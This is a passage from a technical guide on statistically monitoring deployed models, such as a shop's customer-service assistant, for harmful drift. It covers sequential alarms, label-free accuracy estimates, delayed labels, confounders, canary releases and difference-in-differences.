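*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps this alarm rule but estimates the risk with prediction-powered inference, which combines a few labels with many automated verdicts. At each step the monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and a second model supplies verdicts for all 16. The weight on these verdicts can change over time but may depend only on earlier data. If it could depend on the current case, it could be chosen to make that case look worst, and the guarantee would fail.

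They tested the method on a small language model that answers questions. From step 200 they introduced questions that a larger model had got wrong, and the true average risk passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with about 530 for labels alone. In an image test, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone.

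The improvement is modest. A better second model helps more. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model and at step 509 with a much smaller one. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay alarms further. The gain would probably be even smaller for the shop, because its judge produces many false flags and its failures are rare.

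### Adapting to harmless changes

Conformal test martingales bet on how unusual each new case is. The monitor gives a case a strangeness score, such as the size of the system's error on it, and calculates the share of baseline cases with a higher score. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor bets against this even spread, using the same kind of play money as before, and an unusual run of high or low shares makes the money grow.

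The ordinary martingale raises an alarm after any detectable change, including a harmless one. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds a second martingale that tracks only the inputs. When it detects that the inputs have changed, the main monitor reweights the baseline to match the new mix. During the shop's sale, refund questions rose from 20% to 40% of conversations, so each refund case in the baseline would count twice as much and every other case three quarters as much. An alarm would then mean that the assistant handles a given type of question differently from before, or that the new inputs are too unlike the baseline for reweighting to work.

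On a dataset of medical spending, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm after a harmless change in the mix of patients, but WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changed, WATCH detected it after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test. WATCH was also more than three times as fast on two other datasets. Its advantage was much smaller when the comparison used versions of both methods that limit the average run length. WATCH then needed 102 cases against 111 on the medical data, and there was no real difference on a dataset of bicycle rentals.

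The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the weights are correct, but the monitor has to estimate them from data. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem, which in the first four versions of the paper omitted a necessary assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of earlier ones. They report that the assumption holds in the setting they tested, so the experimental results remain valid. The experiments used tabular and image data, so a team monitoring a language model would still have to find a suitable strangeness score for its answers.

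During the sale, more customers get wrong answers, but WATCH should not raise an alarm because the assistant itself hasn't changed. WATCH is the method for a shop that wants to know about changes in the assistant. If the shop wants to know whether more customers are getting wrong answers, it needs Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, which would eventually raise an alarm during the sale if the tolerance were small enough.

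### How often to measure

With more frequent checks, the shop can find a severe failure sooner. If 5% of conversations go wrong, 500 customers get a wrong answer each day, or 3,500 by the end of a week. But if the alarm limit stays the same, more frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose the shop checks reply time every minute and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations above the mean. A healthy system with normally distributed readings would set off this alarm about twice a day. The shop could require the reply time to stay high for ten minutes before raising an alarm, although a slow spell that long can also occur by chance.

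The total number of labels often matters more than how often the shop analyses them. A weekly check of 3,500 labels detects a rise to 3% in about ten days on average, close to the eight days for Shewhart's daily rule, and has far fewer false alarms. But it could miss a sudden collapse for almost a week. CUSUM largely avoids this trade-off because it can use each label as it arrives without discarding the earlier ones.

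The shop can also label more items when it has reason to suspect a problem. In one version of Li's monitor, the share of items sent to an expensive judge rises from a low minimum towards 100% as the evidence of a problem approaches the alarm threshold. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because each decision to sample depends only on past evidence. This version cost 21% to 28% as much as sending every item to the expensive judge, but it detected problems more slowly than versions with a fixed, higher share.

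The right average run length also depends on how disruptive it is to act on an alarm, whatever schedule the shop chooses. A false alarm every month is tolerable if it means an engineer has to read 50 conversations, but not if it takes the assistant offline.

### Slow decline

Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, from 2% to 3.1% in 11 months. A shop that compares each month with the one before will probably never notice. To detect a rise from 2% to 2.1% with 80% power, it would need about 315,000 labels each month, more than all the conversations the assistant handles.

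A monitor that keeps adding recent cases to its baseline has the same weakness. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two slow drifts, only one of which badly harmed a model's accuracy. Conformal martingales behaved much the same in both cases and detected neither drift reliably. Even after a martingale has built up evidence of a change, its value can fall again as cases from the new conditions enter its baseline.

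A fixed baseline prevents this, but the method of comparison can still hide the decline. If the rate rises steadily, its average since monitoring began rises only half as much, so the average is still 2.5% when the current rate reaches 3%. Shewhart's rule would have only about a 3% chance of raising an alarm on a day when the rate has reached 2.5%. Comparing each month with the original May sample is better, but with 3,800 labels a month, the shop would have to wait about ten months to reach 80% power.

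Fitting a straight line through all the monthly rates uses the data more fully. With 12 months of 3,800 labels each, the 95% margin for the slope is about 0.04 points a month, so a rise of 0.1 points a month would be easy to detect. The shop should fit the line on dates it chose in advance, because refitting it every week until it slopes upwards would be another form of repeated testing.

Fixed baselines also go out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they may be inadequate when deployed agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. If the shop starts selling furniture, last May's conversations no longer represent a normal day, and the shop needs a new baseline. Before adopting one, it should label a fresh sample and check that sample against the written limit of 3%, which stays the same when the baseline changes. Otherwise, the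 shop could accept a slightly worse assistant as healthy with each update.

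## Input drift and estimates of accuracy without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many operators monitor the inputs instead and treat drift as a warning that the system's answers are getting worse. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that input drift correlates only weakly with lost performance.

### Types of drift

Let *x* be an input, such as a customer's message, and *y* the correct answer to it. Researchers name each type of drift after the part of the relation between *x* and *y* that changes.

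In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input still has the same correct answer. During the shop's sale, for example, refund questions became more common while the refund rules stayed the same.

In label shift, some correct answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. "Label" here means the correct answer *y*, not a reviewer's verdict. Suppose the assistant sorts enquiries about missing parcels into "late" and "lost", and the shop hires a courier that loses more parcels. More of the enquiries then come from customers with lost parcels, but those customers write the same kinds of messages as before.

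In concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the answer to "Can I return this after three weeks?" changes from yes to no.

Real events often combine these types. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that used details such as breathing rate and how patients arrived to predict which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. Its performance dropped when COVID-19 spread. The pandemic changed who came to hospital and probably also changed what fast breathing meant for a patient's chances of admission.

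### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Suppose the assistant answers questions about delivery and products equally well, and delivery questions double before Christmas, replacing product questions. In January the shop shortens its refund period, and nobody updates the assistant's documents.

| | Healthy | Before Christmas | After the policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund questions | 20% of traffic, 6% wrong | 20%, 6% wrong | 20%, 50% wrong |
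| Delivery questions | 30%, 1% wrong | 60%, 1% wrong | 30%, 1% wrong |
| Product questions | 50%, 1% wrong | 20%, 1% wrong | 50%, 1% wrong |
| Wrong answers overall | 2% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Population stability index (PSI) | | 0.48 | 0 |

The Christmas PSI is nearly twice 0.25, the usual threshold for a large change, yet customers get as many correct answers as before. After the policy change, the PSI is zero even though 1,080 customers a day get a wrong answer.

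Comparing outputs would not help either. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes monitoring without labels as comparing the model's current predictions or confidence with those from an earlier period. After the policy change, the assistant gives the same answers from the same documents, so its outputs match the earlier ones.

Several methods try to close this gap by estimating accuracy itself from unlabelled data. Each of them replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

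### Reweighting old labels

If the shop has labels from a baseline period, it can count each labelled case more or less heavily to match the new mix of inputs:

estimated error rate = average over baseline cases of [*p*new(*x*) / *p*old(*x*)] × error

Here *p*old(*x*) and *p*new(*x*) are the frequencies of input *x* in the two periods, and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an acceptable one. In the WATCH example, refund cases have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0.75, so the estimated error rate for the sale is 0.2 × 2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 1%, or 3%. The estimate is correct even though nobody labelled any of the sale's conversations.

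*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states that reweighting requires the change to be a covariate shift and every new input to be one that could have occurred in the baseline. If the shop starts selling furniture, it has no old labels on sofas to reweight.

The method also fails if the shop mistakes label shift for covariate shift. Suppose the assistant classifies a missing parcel as lost if the customer mentions waiting more than a week, and as late otherwise. In a baseline of 1,000 enquiries, 260 mention such a wait, and 80 of those parcels are late, not lost. Of the 740 parcels in the other enquiries, 20 are lost. The assistant is wrong in 100 cases, or 10%. The next month, 500 of 1,000 enquiries mention waiting more than a week.

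Perhaps customers are just slower to write. This would be covariate shift, and the error rate within each group of messages would stay the same, at 80 in 260 and 20 in 740. Reweighting gives an overall error rate of about 17%.

Or perhaps the courier is losing more parcels, which is label shift. In the baseline, 90% of customers with lost parcels and 10% of customers with late parcels mentioned a long wait. Half the parcels must now be lost if half of all enquiries mention a long wait. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The assistant misclassifies 10% of both late and lost parcels, so its error rate is still 10%.

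The messages and the old labels are the same under both explanations, so the shop cannot choose between 10% and 17% without further information. It could ask the courier how many parcels went missing, or label some of the new enquiries.

### Thresholds on confidence

Many classifiers give each answer a confidence score, and the average of these scores is a simple estimate of accuracy. But models are often too confident about unfamiliar inputs, so the estimate tends to be too high when inputs have drifted, which is when it is most needed.

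Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which needs only the ranking of the scores to be informative:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled baseline cases.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of those cases below it.
3. Count the share of new, unlabelled cases below that threshold, and use it as the estimated error rate.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 baseline conversations are wrong, and only the 20 least confident score below 0.62. If 35 of 1,000 new conversations score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 3.5%. Only the totals need to match, so the 20 least confident conversations can differ from the 20 wrong ones.

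Garg and colleagues tested the threshold method on image and text classifiers, after using baseline data to adjust the confidence scores. For new collections of photographs in the style of ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6 points for average confidence. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 1.6 and 2.4 points. When the new images showed subtypes of each category that were missing from training, the threshold method's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets.

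These results are good for a classifier whose accuracy might fall by 20 points. But the shop wants to detect a one-point rise, and even an error of 0.8 points is almost that large. The shop's assistant also writes free text instead of choosing from a list, so the shop would first have to find a suitable confidence score.

The method assumes that one threshold separates the right share of cases in both periods. Garg and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the method overestimates accuracy if the easiest cases disappear. It also fails after the refund policy changes, because the assistant's confidence in the old deadline doesn't change. The estimate stays at 2% while the true rate is 10.8%.

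### Models trained to disagree

If two models trained separately on the same data give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The share of new cases on which they disagree can therefore serve as an estimate of the error rate, although it misses cases where both give the same wrong answer. In tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by about 6 percentage points on the new photographs.

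Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead train models to disagree. Their method, the Detectron, looks for new cases whose answers the old data does not settle. With 50 unlabelled cases, it works like this:

1. Train a new version of the classifier to give correct answers on the old training data and to contradict the original classifier on the 50 new cases. Contradicting it on all 50 earns less reward than getting one more old case right, so the old data has priority.
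2. Set aside the new cases on which the versions disagree, and train another version to disagree on the rest. Repeat until there are five versions or no cases left.
3. Run the same procedure 100 times on unseen cases from the old data, to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. Raise an alarm if disagreement on the new cases is higher than in 95 of those 100 runs.

Models that have learned the same training data are unlikely to disagree much on new cases that resemble it. They can disagree more on unfamiliar cases, because many different answers are compatible with that data.

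The table shows how often the method detected a harmful shift, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Shift | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 24% | 57% | 82% |

With ten tissue images, the best competing method detected the shift only 42% of the time. A second version of the Detectron, which measures how uncertain the models are as a group, did better on the heart patients and detected the shift 100% of the time with 50 cases.

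The Detectron raises an alarm but does not estimate accuracy. It assumes that the correct answer to each input has stayed the same, so it would miss the change in refund policy, which leaves the questions as familiar as before. It can also raise an alarm when the original classifier still answers the unfamiliar cases correctly. The shifts in these experiments all reduced accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms after harmless shifts.

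*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested a successor called D3M on both kinds of shift. In D3M, the classifier's last layer gives a range of plausible outputs. D3M draws many alternative sets of answers from this range, finds the set that differs most from the classifier's usual answers, and compares that difference with the differences for baseline data. It doesn't train new models after deployment or need the old training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

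Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether hospital patients would die within 14 days. They first trained it on records from before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They then trained it only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages. Its performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the shift.

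D3M's results on small samples were unstable. With 20 heart patients, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. The Detectron detected it 57% of the time. The comparison seems to give D3M an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a 10% false-alarm rate but list the same Detectron figures that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

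The shop couldn't use either method on its assistant because it rents the language model and can't retrain it or alter its last layer. It could use them on a small classifier of its own, such as one that sorts messages by topic.

### Why concept drift defeats every method

Two hypothetical shops run identical assistants and have the same customer messages, answers, confidence scores and labels from last year. One shop has just changed its refund policy, so its assistant's error rate is 10.8%, while the other's is 2%. Any calculation based on this data gives both shops the same estimated error rate, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

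Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on shifted data without an assumption about the shift that determines how correct answers now depend on inputs. This holds even with unlimited labeled data from before the shift and unlimited unlabeled inputs from after it. A better algorithm cannot remove this limit, because the data do not contain the missing information.

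Ginsberg and colleagues write that without labels, covariate shift is the only type of shift anyone can identify. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that detectors can identify more if they make assumptions. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) does this by assuming that the only change is in how often each correct answer occurs. The two positions are compatible, since label shift usually changes the inputs too and a detector can notice that, but the detector needs its assumption to interpret the change as label shift.

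A shop that relies mainly on label-free estimates can guard against a large concept drift with a few hours of labelling, which can reveal errors that no amount of unlabelled data would. If reviewers label 100 random conversations and the shop raises an alarm at six or more wrong answers, it will detect the 10.8% error rate more than 95% of the time. On a healthy day, the same rule gives a false alarm about 1.5% of the time.

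### Sequential alarms without labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method from the previous section raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by a harmful amount, but it needs a label for every case it uses. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replace the labels with a second model's predictions of how large the main model's error will be on each case. They flag a case if the predicted error is above a threshold, which they choose on labelled baseline data so that few flags are false.

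The second model can be poor at predicting the exact size of errors, as long as it usually ranks bad cases above good ones. The monitor raises an alarm when:

share flagged now − share falsely flagged in the baseline − margin > share correctly flagged in the baseline + margin

The margins allow for sampling error and for checking after every case. The shop's judge could serve as the second model. In the baseline it flagged 6.5% of conversations, with false flags making up 4.9 percentage points and real failures 1.6. If it now flags 8%, the left side is 8% − 4.9% = 3.1% before the margin, well above 1.6%, so the alarm goes off with enough conversations.

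The false-alarm guarantee assumes that, on average since monitoring began, false flags make up no larger a share of all cases than in the baseline. If the judge becomes stricter, or customers start asking about furniture that the judge checks badly, false flags could rise from 4.9% to 6.4% of cases and cause the same alarm while the assistant is healthy. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but they set their thresholds so that at most 20% of flags were false in the baseline. Three quarters of the judge's flags are false, so even a modest relative increase in false flags could look like a serious failure.

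The assumption also does not ensure that the monitor detects real failures. After the policy change, a second model that learned from the old refund rules would predict no extra errors, so the alarm would not go off.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on natural changes in US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on the other states' records from 2014 to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The alarm came an average of about 430 cases after the shift began. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. The researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts were probably too small to matter.

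Later work has partly returned to using labels. Zhang and colleagues use a few labels in their prediction-powered monitor because label-free methods need assumptions about the model's calibration to control false alarms. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses only unlabelled data. It estimates both the model's current performance and how much performance would recover if engineers repaired each problem in the data, so that they can start with the repair that would help most.

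### Delayed labels and substitute outcomes

Some labels do arrive, but late. Complaints about false refund deadlines take weeks to reach the shop, and a hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient survived that long.

The delay adds directly to the time it takes to detect a failure. In the previous section, a CUSUM with a threshold of 5.7 detected a rise from 2% to 3% in 4.3 days. If every label took four weeks to arrive, the alarm would come after about 32 days, by which time 3,200 additional customers would have received a wrong answer.

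Late labels can also make recent weeks look too good. Suppose 200 of each week's conversations eventually lead to a complaint, but only 20 of the complaints arrive within a week. A chart of all complaints received so far shows 200 for old weeks and 20 for the latest one. The shop should compare the latest week's 20 with the number of complaints that had arrived for earlier weeks after the same amount of time.

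Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a substitute outcome that is known sooner. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital can measure how well the same predictions separate patients who survive five days from those who do not. They argue that the substitute need not meet the strict standards for substitute outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm about a model is much less serious than a wrong conclusion about a treatment.

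A substitute outcome can only reveal problems that affect it. If a hospital changes its care after discharge, deaths in the first five days may stay the same while later deaths change. The model's 30-day predictions could then become wrong, and the five-day figures would not show it. The shop might use repeat contacts within two days as a substitute for a count of wrong answers, but these contacts, like complaints, miss customers who believed the wrong answer.

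To validate a substitute, the shop can take past months whose labels have all arrived and check whether repeat contacts were high in the months with many wrong answers. It should repeat the check as later labels come in.

### Evidence from deployed clinical AI

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis from laboratory data, and D predicted bad outcomes from scans. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during the study. Final outcomes took one to three days for system A, but two to eight weeks for system C.

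The table gives the study's two performance measures, AUC and calibration slope, before deployment, in the first six months, and from then on. The AUC measures how well the predicted risks separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are realistic. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

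| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration worsened within six months while the AUC hardly changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late, after doctors had already received misleading risk estimates. System D is an exception, since its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months.

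Early loss of calibration is also a problem for accuracy estimates that use a model's confidence instead of labels. If predicted risks stop matching actual event rates as a system deteriorates, estimates based on them may become unreliable at the same time.

Kopanitsa then compared calibration with several signals that need no labels. The share of missing inputs was the signal most consistently related to calibration. In system A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The corresponding falls in the other systems were 0.38, 0.24 and 0.21. Changes in patient demographics had coefficients of 0.03 to 0.06, with intervals that all included zero. In models that pooled the systems, signals about data handling explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for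 signals about the patient population.

Kopanitsa stresses that these are associations. Missing inputs and poor calibration could both have increased over time for some other reason. The reported intervals also seem narrow if each system contributed only about two dozen monthly observations. In the study, missing inputs and delays rose before or alongside the loss of calibration, so it is unclear how much warning they would have given.

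Few comparable studies exist. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of clinical AI after development, found by searching four databases. It describes direct evidence from live use as limited and concentrated in radiology and high-income settings.

Still, the result suggests that a team should watch for missing inputs before demographic drift, because a missing input leaves the model with less information about a person, while demographic drift shows that different people are using the system. For the shop, the equivalent signal is the share of conversations in which the order lookup returns no record.

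## Separating system changes from changes in users and measurement

A rise in wrong answers can be real, large and precisely measured, and still have nothing to do with the assistant. The sale in the first section, which brought in more refund questions, was a confounder of this kind, and live traffic has several:

| Confounder | How it could move the shop's numbers |
|---|---|
| User mix | A courier strike brings in more customers with disputes, which are harder to answer. |
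| Volume | Twice as many people use the assistant, so the shop gets twice as many complaints. |
| Calendar | Returns peak in January, and weekend customers ask different questions. |
| Simultaneous releases | A new returns page goes live on the same day as a new model. |
| Publicity | A newspaper reports one false refund promise, and customers who would have stayed silent start to complain. |
| Logging | New software counts a conversation as two if the customer pauses for 30 minutes. |

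Logging changes are easy to miss because they can make a system look better. If new logging software splits a tenth of conversations in two, the shop records 11,000 a day instead of 10,000, and the same 200 wrong answers make up 1.8% instead of 2%. The shop can measure the difference by running the old and new software side by side for a week. A change in the judge can also distort the numbers, and the shop can detect it with the anchors described earlier.

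Users can also cause errors. *Canarying Releases*, Google's chapter on releasing software, gives the example of a web server's "not found" errors, which rise if someone posts a broken link on a popular discussion board. Engineers can leave this error code out of the comparison and test separately whether a particular page loads. Fixed test prompts serve the same purpose for the assistant, because customers can't affect them.

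A dated list of releases, promotions, press reports and logging changes is easy to keep and often suggests an explanation. But an event in the same week as a change in the signal isn't necessarily the cause. To test an explanation, the shop needs a comparison that holds the suspected confounder constant.

### Standardising to a fixed mix

Suppose the shop sorts conversations into simple questions and disputes, and the assistant gets 1% of the simple questions and 5% of the disputes wrong. In May, 75% of conversations are simple questions, so the overall error rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%, or 2%. In June, a courier strike changes the mix to 50/50, and the rate rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5%, or 3%.

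Standardisation calculates what June's rate would have been with May's mix:

standardised rate = Σ (group's share in May) × (group's error rate in June)

The assistant still gets 1% of simple questions and 5% of disputes wrong, so the standardised error rate is 2%. If reviewers label 2,000 conversations of each type in June and find 20 wrong answers to simple questions and 100 to disputes, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points.

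The previous section reweighted old labels to estimate the current error rate. Standardisation uses new labels, so it can also detect a decline within a group, such as more wrong answers about refunds after a policy change. The shop should report both June figures. The 3% is the share of customers who got a wrong answer, and the 2% shows that the assistant has not become worse at the work it did in May.

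The calculation is less clear when the mix and the assistant change together. Suppose the mix moves to 50/50 and the error rate for disputes also rises to 7%. The overall rate is now 4%, two percentage points higher than in May. The shop will attribute more or less of that rise to the assistant depending on which mix it uses for the comparison.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses a shared mix that gives more weight to inputs common in both periods. If a group's shares in the two periods are *p* and *q*, its weight is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). For the shop, this gives 64% simple questions and 36% disputes.

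| Mix used for the comparison | Rise due to the assistant | Rise due to the mix |
|---|---|---|
| May's (75/25) | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| June's (50/50) | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Shared (64/36) | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

All three rows are correct. They differ because some of the extra wrong answers depended on both changes. The customer had a dispute and would not have come in May, and the assistant had become worse at disputes. For a monthly chart, the shop should choose one mix and keep it. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a system that automates such calculations for over 130 related metrics, with contributions that add up exactly to the observed change. An exact sum can make the split look more conclusive than it is, since a different reference mix would give a different split.

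### Groups without a baseline, and what remains

If the shop starts selling furniture in June, May has no furniture questions to compare with. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) addresses this problem in credit models. Banks often judge these models by the KS statistic, the largest gap between a model's score distributions for good and bad borrowers. A larger value is better. Wang notes that a change in the mix of products can lower the statistic even when the model ranks borrowers as well as before.

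Wang proposes a fixed order of checks:

1. Confirm that the fall is larger than chance would explain and exceeds the bank's limit.
2. Set aside products that exist in only one of the two periods, and reweight the others to the current mix.
3. If a large fall remains, reweight the old cases again so that their individual inputs, such as borrowers' incomes, match the current ones.
4. Treat whatever is still unexplained as possible deterioration of the model.

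The new products need separate monitoring until they have their own baseline. This order makes sense because the early checks take little effort and often end the investigation.

The unexplained part doesn't prove that the model got worse, because Cai and colleagues point out that measurement errors, users' behaviour or unrecorded factors can also change the relation between inputs and outcomes. The disputes during a courier strike may be more complicated than those in May. Splitting disputes into smaller groups would help, but each group would then have few labels, and with enough groups one of them will look bad by chance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for badly affected subgroups, but an expert must first choose the minimum subgroup size and the smallest decline of interest.

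### Variables that the failure changes

Adjusting for conversation length can also hide a real failure. Customers who get a wrong answer often write back, so wrong answers make conversations longer. Suppose 80% of conversations with a wrong answer run past ten messages, compared with 1% of other conversations, and a fault doubles the number of wrong answers from 200 to 400 a day.

| | Healthy | After the fault |
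|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 258, of which 160 wrong (62%) | 416, of which 320 wrong (77%) |
| Short conversations | 9,742, of which 40 wrong (0.4%) | 9,584, of which 80 wrong (0.8%) |
| Overall error rate | 2% | 4% |
| Standardised to the healthy mix of lengths | 2% | 2.8% |

The fault caused the additional long conversations, so standardising for length removes most of its effect. An analyst who assumed that customers had brought harder problems might make this adjustment and get a rate of 2.8%, which is below the shop's 3% limit, although the true rate is 4%.

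The shop should adjust only for factors that were fixed before the assistant replied, such as the customer's first message, the type of order and the time of day. If it classifies conversations by their full text, it may count a simple question that the assistant answered badly as a dispute. When a customer comes back, even the first message of the new conversation may reflect an earlier wrong answer. The shop can avoid this by looking only at each customer's first contact about an order.

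### Running both versions at once

If the shop suspects a particular release, it can randomly assign each customer to the old or the new version for the same two weeks. Both groups then include similar shares of disputes, and the same weekends, news reports and logging software affect both. Random assignment also balances confounders nobody has thought of, which standardisation can't do.

The calculation is the same as for May and June, so the shop still needs about 3,800 labels per version to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version so that nobody switches versions halfway through a problem. When it calculates the interval, it should allow for several conversations coming from the same customer.

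This design assumes that the two versions differ only in the change under test, and that one group's version doesn't affect the other group. The first assumption fails if the new version logs conversations differently, or if it crashes and leaves no record of its worst cases. A simple check is to count the customers recorded in each group. If the shop assigned them evenly but the records contain 50,000 from one group and 48,000 from the other, some data is probably missing, because chance would almost never produce such a gap.

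An experiment also misses faults that both versions share. If the refund documents are out of date, both versions give the same wrong deadline and the difference between them is zero. *canary analysis* (2018) describes an automated tool at Google that checks only whether the new version is meaningfully worse and does not try to establish whether either version is healthy in absolute terms. The shop still has to compare both groups with its written standard.

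### Gradual release

Companies usually don't want to expose half their customers to an untested version, so they can give it to a small group, called the canary, and use everyone else as the control. This limits any damage and still provides a comparison.

The two groups need separate error rates, because a small canary barely affects the total. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but gets 5% of the traffic, so it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate. If the shop's new version handled 5% of conversations and gave wrong answers in 6% of them, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.2%. A canary of that size would handle 500 conversations a day, so collecting 3,800 labels would take about eight days even if reviewers read every conversation.

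Engineers often choose a convenient canary, such as a single server or country, so it may differ from the control in more than the software it runs. Google's chapter warns that a difference between the groups can come from their machines as much as from the new software. Performance faults may appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight can miss them. The chapter also strongly recommends testing one release at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signals.

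Releasing a new version gradually over several days can also distort comparisons with the old one. Suppose both versions have an error rate of 2% on Monday and 4% on Saturday, when customers have harder questions. If the new version gets 5% of conversations on Monday and 50% on Saturday, its error rate across the two days combined will be higher than the old version's, even though they are equally good.

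| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 wrong of 500 (2%) | 190 wrong of 9,500 (2%) |
| Saturday | 200 wrong of 5,000 (4%) | 200 wrong of 5,000 (4%) |
| Both days | 210 wrong of 5,500 (3.8%) | 390 wrong of 14,500 (2.7%) |

The new version looks much worse overall only because most of its conversations took place on the difficult day. The shop should compare the versions within each day and then average the differences.

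### Difference-in-differences

Sometimes one group already has the new version and the shop can no longer assign customers at random. Suppose the shop installed it on its website on June 1 but kept the old version in its phone app. App customers ask easier questions, so comparing them with website customers in June alone would be misleading. Comparing website customers in May and June would also be misleading, because a courier strike began on June 1.

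Difference-in-differences uses the change in the app to estimate how much the website would have changed anyway:

| | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website (new version from June) | 2.2% | 3.7% | +1.5 points |
| App (old version throughout) | 1.6% | 2.3% | +0.7 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.8 points |

The estimated effect of the new version is an increase of 0.8 points, about half the increase in the website's own figures. This estimate is less precise than a simple comparison because it combines sampling errors from four groups. With 3,800 labels in each group, the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 1.8 points. Reducing the margin of error to half a point would take about 14,700 labels in each group.

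The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends, which *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines as:

E(*Y*₁⁰ − *Y*₀⁰ | *A*) = E(*Y*₁⁰ − *Y*₀⁰)

Here *Y*₀⁰ and *Y*₁⁰ are the outcomes that would occur before and after the release date if nobody received the new version, and *A* is the group. The equation means that the average change would have been the same in both groups. The groups may start at different levels, as the website and the app do. The method also assumes that the coming release had no effect in May, which would be false if staff had already rewritten the website's documents to prepare for it.

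Nobody can check parallel trends directly, because the website received the new version and its error rate without that version is unknown. A strike that mainly delayed website orders would violate the assumption. The assumption could also fail on an additive scale if the strike multiplied error rates instead of adding to them. In that case, the app's rise from 1.6% to 2.3% would correspond to a rise from 2.2% to about 3.2% on the website, and the new version's effect would be about 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.8.

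Earlier months give some indication of whether the assumption is reasonable. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) discusses an approach that uses how far the trends differed before a change to limit how far they may differ after it. If the gap between website and app had previously moved by at most 0.3 points from one month to the next, the shop could report an effect of 0.5 to 1.1 points, before allowing for sampling error.

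### Spillover between groups

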